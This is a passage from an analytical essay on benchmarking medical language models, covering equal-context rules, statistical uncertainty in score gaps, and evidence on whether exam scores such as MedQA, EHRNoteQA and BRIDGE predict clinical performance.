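Differences in reasoning may matter most. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open models on 326,100 closed-book medical questions, nearly all in Chinese. Models trained to reason before answering beat the others by 20 to 40 percentage points. The two groups differed in other ways too, so reasoning probably doesn't account for the whole gap. But even 20 points is more than twice the 8.8-point gap in correct answers between Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B. If a medical model may reason for 8,000 tokens and a general model has to answer at once, the exam could easily end up measuring the effect of that difference.

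Equal token limits don't fully solve the problem for a pair like HuatuoGPT-o1 and Qwen2.5, because only HuatuoGPT-o1 has learned to make good use of the extra tokens. Testers could add a third model by training Qwen2.5 for just as long on non-medical reasoning problems. A difference between this model and HuatuoGPT-o1 would be much better evidence about the effect of the medical content in the training.

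Search should be off for every model if the exam is meant to test reading. If search is on, every model should search the same collection with the same software. Otherwise, a model with a better search engine may appear to be better at reading.

### The same text in different tokens

Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes it difficult to give them all the same text. When a document is too long, testers often cut out the middle until it fits the model's limit, so two models with a limit of 128,000 tokens can receive different amounts of text.

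Fan and colleagues measured this for the English guidelines in MedOdyssey. GPT-4o used 0.275 tokens per character and Yarn-Mistral, a small open model, used 0.355. The amount of text that fits is:

characters = token limit / tokens per character

This gives 128,000 / 0.275, or about 465,000 characters, for GPT-4o and 128,000 / 0.355, or about 361,000, for Yarn-Mistral. GPT-4o's input would therefore hold roughly 105,000 more characters of the same guidelines. If the enoxaparin dose were in that part, Yarn-Mistral would get the question wrong because the answer was missing from its input.

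The "maximum identical context" rule prevents this. Testers find the model that needs the most tokens per character, work out how much text fits within its limit, and give every model that much. In this example, each model would receive the same 361,000 characters, which would take up all 128,000 of Yarn-Mistral's tokens but only about 99,000 of GPT-4o's.

The differences are greater in Chinese. On the Chinese medical book, GPT-4 used 1.402 tokens per character and the open model InternLM2 used 0.899. A limit of 128,000 tokens therefore holds about 91,000 characters for GPT-4 and 142,000 for InternLM2. Without the rule, InternLM2 would have to search over 50% more text than GPT-4.

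Giving every model the same texts means that some never reach their full capacity. Fan and colleagues accept this because both the length and the subject of the surrounding text affected the scores of GPT-4o and Moonshot-v1 in the counting tasks. They would also have to shorten the texts for a new model that needs more tokens per character than the rest, although newer models tend to need fewer.

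The rule can also hide a real advantage. A hospital wants to know if one model can take in the whole record and another can't. The longest history in *MedLoCoMo*, for example, is too long for Gemma 3 and MedGemma but fits easily in GPT-5.1's context window. Comparing Gemma 3 with MedGemma is still fair because both have the same limit. The comparison with GPT-5.1 would be better with two scores, one for the histories that every model can take in and one for all the histories.

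### How big does a gap have to be?

Even under equal conditions, one model may win because the questions happened to suit it. The standard error indicates how much a score would typically vary if the testers drew a new set of similar questions. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n independent questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model scored 44% on a hypothetical exam with 250 questions, 25 on each of 10 patients, the formula would give a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 250), or about 3.1 percentage points. A rough 95% range is two standard errors either way, from 38% to 50%.

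But 25 questions about one patient are not independent. If the record is badly organised, or the model misreads the date of an operation, several answers may be wrong for the same reason. When there are m questions per patient and the answers within a patient have a correlation of ρ, the standard error has to be multiplied by:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 1.84, from 3.1 to 5.8 points. The range widens to between 32% and 56%, and the 250 questions give about as much information as 74 independent ones. Writing more questions about the same ten patients would hardly help. Asking two questions about each of 125 patients instead would bring the standard error down to 3.3 points.

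*MedLoCoMo* has about 119 answerable questions for each of its 100 patients and gives no error bars for its main results. If answers about the same patient had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the 8.8-point gap between the two 27B models would be about 2.1 points, so the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.1-point gap between the 4B models would be just over two standard errors, so chance would be a more plausible explanation there. The true correlation could be higher or lower, but the researchers could calculate it from their data.

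### Comparing models question by question

Those estimates treat the two models as if they had taken separate exams. When both answer the same questions, testers can compare them one question at a time, which usually reduces the uncertainty. Questions that are hard for every model lower both scores without affecting the difference between them.

Suppose a second model scores 50% on the invented exam, 6 points more than the first. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the questions as independent again. If the testers look only at the two totals, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a gap of 6 could easily be chance. Now suppose they line up the answers:

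| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 95 | 15 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 110 |

The models got the same result on 205 questions, so only the other 45 can show which is better. The second model won 30 of these and the first won 15. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The standard error of the difference is now 2.7 points, so the second model's 6-point lead looks real.

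The benefit is larger when the models agree more often. If they had differed on 105 questions, with only the second model correct on 60 and only the first correct on 45, the second would still lead by 6 points, but the standard error of that lead would be 4.1 points. The benefit should be larger for matched pairs than for most others, because two models with the same origin are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

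Vishwanath and colleagues compared models on MedQA using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which two models differ. In the first version of their study, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4%. The test found a significant difference although the models' 95% ranges overlapped, and the difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. That correction matters in large rankings because thirteen equally good models form 78 pairs, and about four of those would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

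McNemar's test doesn't account for several questions being about the same patient. Testers can account for this by resampling whole patients, keeping each patient's questions together. AlMannaa and colleagues resampled individual questions instead. This makes no difference for EHRNoteQA, which has one question per patient, but EHR-DS-QA has 478 questions about only 70 patients, so their results on it probably look more certain than they are.

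## Do open-book scores predict performance on medical work?

A hospital wants a model that will do well on its own patients' records. A fair exam ranking helps it choose one only if the models would rank in roughly the same order on that work. To show this, researchers need evidence that models with higher exam scores also do better on real tasks, and that the exam questions resemble those tasks.

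The scores themselves don't have to match. If every model lost exactly 30 points on moving from the exam to the ward, the exam would still predict the order perfectly. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, 0 means they have no relationship and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

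### MedQA questions matched to hospital cases

Alaa and colleagues made this kind of comparison for MedQA, the closed-book licensing exam. For each question, they found ten notes from a large academic hospital in which a doctor had written the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, under "Assessment and Plan". They tested the models on both the exam questions and the matching patients.

They also calculated α, a model's accuracy on the real cases that match the questions it got right:

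α = P(right on the real case | right on the MedQA question)

The last column below is the counterpart of α for questions the model got wrong. We can calculate it from the published figures, assuming they all cover the same questions, because overall accuracy on real cases is a weighted average of α and this counterpart.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, MedQA question right (α) | Real cases, MedQA question wrong |
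|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the real cases, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on the real cases. The squared differences in rank sum to 57.5, so the rank correlation is 1 − 345/336, or about −0.03. The table therefore shows practically no relationship, though Alaa and colleagues call it "modest". They also write that GPT-4 led on MedQA, but the table puts PMY MedLLama ahead. Swapping those two on MedQA would change the correlation only to −0.08.

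Seven models are too few to show whether open-book scores predict performance on medical work. The 95% range for this correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The models are also old.

Alaa and colleagues point out that GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. If it left about 42% of the cases unanswered, it was as accurate as Llama 3 on the rest. But leaving GPT-4 out raises the correlation only to about 0.1, so its missing answers don't explain why the correlation is low.

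Matching questions to notes by their answer is a more serious weakness. Suppose a MedQA question describes a pregnant woman with a clot, and the answer is enoxaparin. The matching notes might include those of a man who gets enoxaparin routinely after a hip operation. The two patients get the same drug for different reasons. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity. The exam also offered answer options and the real cases did not, which probably explains part of the general drop.

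They conclude that a right answer on MedQA is weak evidence of success on the matching cases, because α is only slightly higher than overall accuracy. But overall accuracy already includes the cases behind α. It is fairer to compare α with the last column, and that gap is large for most models. PMY MedLLama was right on 45% of the real cases when it had answered the exam question correctly and on about 9% when it had not. Knowing the fact may have helped, or common diagnoses may be easier in both settings. Either way, MedQA results seem to help predict which cases a model will get right, even though they failed to rank the models.

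The experiment is only indirect evidence about open-book exams. The real cases came with a doctor's note to read, so they were closer to an open-book exam than MedQA is. MedQA, a test of recall, failed to predict how models ranked on those cases. That is a good reason to try an exam that includes records, but it doesn't show that such an exam would predict performance any better.

### Clinicians' marks on questions about records

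Kweon and colleagues tested this for EHRNoteQA, their open-book exam on discharge summaries. They had 19 models answer 300 questions that other medical experts had asked about real discharge summaries. Three clinicians each marked all 19 models' answers to 100 of the questions as right or wrong. Kweon's team then compared the resulting rankings with the models' rankings on EHRNoteQA and a dozen other tests. The table gives the correlations, averaged across the three clinicians.

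| Exam | What the model gets | Rank correlation with clinicians' marks |
|---|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA, free text | Discharge summaries | 0.79 |
| EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | Discharge summaries | 0.77 |
| MMLU, clinical subjects | Question only | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | Question only | 0.68 |
| emrQA | Discharge summary | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA | Question only | 0.64 |
| MedQA | Question only | 0.59 |
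| An earlier set by Yue and colleagues | Discharge summary | 0.52 |

This is the best evidence so far that an open-book score can predict how clinicians will judge a model's work. The three clinicians' rankings correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.95, so a correlation of 0.79 is close to the highest anyone could expect.

The other two exams on discharge summaries predicted the marks no better than the clinical subjects in MMLU, which is closed-book, and one of them did worse than MedQA, so supplying a record was not enough by itself. Their questions mostly follow fixed templates, whereas clinicians reviewed and revised the questions in EHRNoteQA. TruthfulQA has nothing to do with patient records but still had a correlation of 0.68, which suggests that a good part of every correlation in the table reflects the models' general ability.

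With 19 models, the 95% range around 0.79 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so EHRNoteQA's lead over the nearest exams could be due to chance. For one of the three clinicians, the clinical subjects in MMLU predicted the marks slightly better than the free-text version.

The study also covers only a small part of what hospitals would want to know. The models date from around 2023. The exam and the clinicians' questions both used records from the same Boston hospital, because no other collection was open to researchers. The comparison used only EHRNoteQA's shorter records, of up to 3,000 tokens, and scores on these did not reliably predict scores on its longer ones. Mistral-7b-Instruct dropped from 82.0% to 64.9% on records of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while the larger Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct barely changed, from 87.5% to 86.6%. The correlation of 0.79 may therefore not hold for a 60,000-token record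 like the enoxaparin patient's.

Clinicians' marks in a study also don't measure how well a model performs in use. No published study appears to compare models' open-book scores with their performance once hospitals are using them.

### What 92 and 44.8 mean

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks, such as identifying the drugs in a note, predicting a diagnosis and assigning billing codes. The tasks use 59 collections of real clinical text in nine languages, including hospital notes, case reports and online consultations. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in June 2026. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* announced that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. These widely reported scores seem to show that exam results don't predict performance on medical work.

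In the paper, the two figures belong to different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the US licensing exam and 44.2 on BRIDGE. The 44.8 is Gemini-2.5-Flash's score. That slip hardly matters, since the two models are so close, but the comparison has a bigger problem. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) took 44.8% to mean that the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks. BRIDGE's overall score is an average of different measures, and the best scores vary enormously by type of task:

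| Task | Best score without examples |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 70.9 |
| Summarising | 34.7 |
| Answering questions | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

Including more coding tasks in the test would lower the average score for the same models, and including more sorting tasks would raise it. Wu and colleagues list the mixed measures as a limitation. A low score on a summary also doesn't mean the same thing as a wrong exam answer.

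One model's drop from 92 to 44.2 doesn't show that exams fail to predict performance on medical work, because the models could still rank in the same order. But BRIDGE does show that the ranking can depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 beat the medical model MedGemma-27B by 44.2 to 40.8. With five, MedGemma-27B was level or slightly ahead, at 52.0 to 51.4, and the score of another medical model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, rose from 14.2 to 33.1. A hospital that plans to put solved examples in its prompts should look at scores from an exam that also includes them.

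### Few exams come with evidence

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria, to review 56 medical tests for language models, including MedQA, EHRNoteQA, MedOdyssey and BRIDGE. A language model proposed a score from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and researchers with experience in clinical computing checked the evidence and decided the final score.

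One criterion in the review is whether test scores correlate with real clinical performance. For 45% of the tests, the developers ignored this question, and for another 53% they discussed it without giving data. Only one test, possibly EHRNoteQA, came with any preliminary evidence. (The review equates 53% with 28 tests, so the percentages are probably out of 53 tests rather than 56.) Only 21 of the 56 tests used highly realistic scenarios.

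Chen and colleagues worked from published papers, code and websites, so a low score means that nobody has shown the test to be valid. The test may still be valid. They also ran their own check, comparing three models' scores on BRIDGE and MedQA with the same models' scores on 100 clinical cases from the journal *JAMA*. Scores on the cases had a correlation of 0.995 with BRIDGE scores and 0.946 with MedQA scores. With only three models, correlations this high can arise by chance, and even 0.995 is not statistically significant. Published cases also differ from the work done in a hospital.

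### Three kinds of medical reading

With so little direct evidence, a hospital has to judge how closely an exam resembles the work it wants a model to do. The closest match is chart review, which means going through a patient's record to answer a question. A model does much the same in *MedLoCoMo*, although that exam replaces the notes with generated conversations. The biggest difference is that an exam states the question, whereas a doctor admitting the enoxaparin patient may not know that the kidneys are the problem until they see the laboratory table.

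This difference can change which model looks best. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems in Chinese. In one set of cases, the prompt gave the question and only the facts needed to answer it. In another, the system received a patient's complete laboratory report, including irrelevant results, and had to work out what was wrong. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.19. Qwen3.8-Max fell from third place to ninth, and OpenEvidence rose from seventh to first, although the researchers had to use it through its website. The 95% range for the correlation is −0.51 to 0.73, so ten systems are again too few to establish much.

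On the laboratory reports, the systems earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information but only 16% of those for recommending what to do next. An exam that requires finding a weight or a kidney result tests whether systems can identify relevant information, which they already do fairly well.

A typical open-book question supplies the right page, but a doctor using guidelines has to decide which one applies, check that it covers the patient, and sometimes choose between two that disagree. Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, all of which scored at least 97.5% on multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend. None earned more than two-thirds of the points for applying a guideline to a stated case. Some of the lost points may reflect the marking, which followed mostly Chinese guidelines and may not have credited equivalent international advice.

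When a model summarises a record, it has no question to answer, so it has to decide what the next doctor needs to know. The most likely failure is leaving something out. A model could answer every exam question about the enoxaparin patient's kidneys and still not mention them in a summary. Scores on separate questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a model summarises records.

### Who chooses the documents, and what state they are in

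In a hospital, either a search program chooses the documents or the model has to find them. *MedAgentBench* tests the second case with 300 tasks in a simulated record system holding more than 700,000 pieces of data. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* describes the benchmark's records as fragmented, incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and reports a best success rate of 69.67%. A model that reads well but searches badly could do well in an open-book exam and fail on these tasks. This matters less in a hospital whose software always supplies the same three documents.

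Exam writers also tend to tidy their material. If two notes from the same morning give different weights for a patient, there may be no single right answer to mark against. But that is when a doctor most needs the model to point out the problem. Tests based on real cases can be tidied too. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 100 cases from written consultations between family doctors and specialists at Stanford. They altered details to protect patients and added information where a case was unclear. They acknowledge that the additions may have improved the scores of both models and doctors.

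They also made 1,000 variants by changing details, such as the patient's medical history, in ways that specialists judged irrelevant to the right recommendation. Every model did worse on the variants. An exam with only one version of each case would not reveal this weakness.

### Errors that differ in harm

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about patients on enoxaparin and get ten wrong. One gives the wrong admission date ten times, and the other gives double the correct dose ten times. Most exams would give both models 90%, and a right-or-wrong check against clinicians' marks would not distinguish them either.

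NOHARM, the test built from the Stanford consultations, handles this by rating each possible action. Three doctors rated 4,249 actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic, on a nine-point scale that covers both how appropriate the action is and how much harm a mistake could cause. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. By that standard, the main systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37%.

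More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Open-book exams with short answers are poorly suited to finding omissions, because each question already points to what matters. The count of omissions may be somewhat too high, since the program that marked the answers often treated an action as missing if the model only implied it.

NOHARM also shows why a model's own score may not predict what happens to patients. In a randomised study, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Doctors did better with access to AI than without it, but they often left out the model's good recommendations and still scored below the leading models alone. If doctors ignore many of a model's recommendations, a better model may improve their decisions by less than its score suggests.

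### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would start from a narrow claim, for example that scores on a particular open-book exam predict how well models answer doctors' questions about long hospital records. The researchers would need many more models than anyone has used so far. If the measured correlation were 0.7, its approximate 95% range would be:

| Models tested | 95% range |
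|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.54 to 0.81 |

Forty models would be a reasonable minimum for testing whether open-book scores predict performance on medical work, and they should include matched pairs of medical and general models. A mixture of very weak and very strong models produces a high correlation on almost any test. Because hospitals will be choosing among the strong ones, the researchers should also calculate the correlation for the best ten alone.

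Every model would take the open-book exam, the same exam without the text, and a closed-book exam such as MedQA. The researchers could then ask whether the open-book score adds anything to what the closed-book score already predicts. If r_ow is the correlation between the open-book exam and the real work, r_cw the one between the closed-book exam and the work, and r_oc the one between the two exams, the partial correlation is:

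(r_ow − r_oc × r_cw) / √((1 − r_oc²) × (1 − r_cw²))

If open-book scores have a correlation of 0.8 with performance on medical work, closed-book scores have a correlation of 0.6 with it, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, then the partial correlation between open-book scores and the work, controlling for closed-book scores, is about 0.67. The open-book exam would then add a lot. If both exams had a correlation of 0.8 with the work and 0.9 with each other, the partial correlation would be about 0.31, and a hospital could use the cheaper closed-book exam nearly as well.

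The real tasks should come from several hospitals' recent records, which no model could have seen in training. Doctors would supply the questions they asked that week, including those the record could not answer, and each hospital's own software would choose the documents. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks themselves and publish only the results, so hospitals reluctant to share records wouldn't have to. At first, the models' answers could be hidden from doctors so that a bad one couldn't hurt anyone.

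Two clinicians would mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rate the possible harm of every error and omission. For 40 models and 200 tasks, that makes 16,000 markings, which would take more than 1,300 hours at five minutes each. A model judge could do most of the marking if its marks were first shown to be close enough to the clinicians' on a sample. Wu and colleagues checked their judge for NOHARM this way, and its agreement with doctors (a kappa of 0.80) was about as high as the doctors' agreement with one another (0.78). Existing marks might also help test a judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) brings together 9,217 scores that physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, though nine models are too few to validate an exam.

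The researchers should publish the exam scores and the ranking they expect before anyone marks the real tasks. Otherwise they could try several exams and report only the one that happened to match the results on those tasks.

If the exam passed, researchers could then run a randomised trial in which doctors do the same kind of chart review with either a high-scoring or a lower-scoring model. Both models would have to be safe enough to use. The researchers would compare the harmful errors left in the doctors' final decisions. If the doctors did equally well with both models, the difference in exam scores would have little practical value for that task, even if the scores correctly predicted which model reads better on its own.
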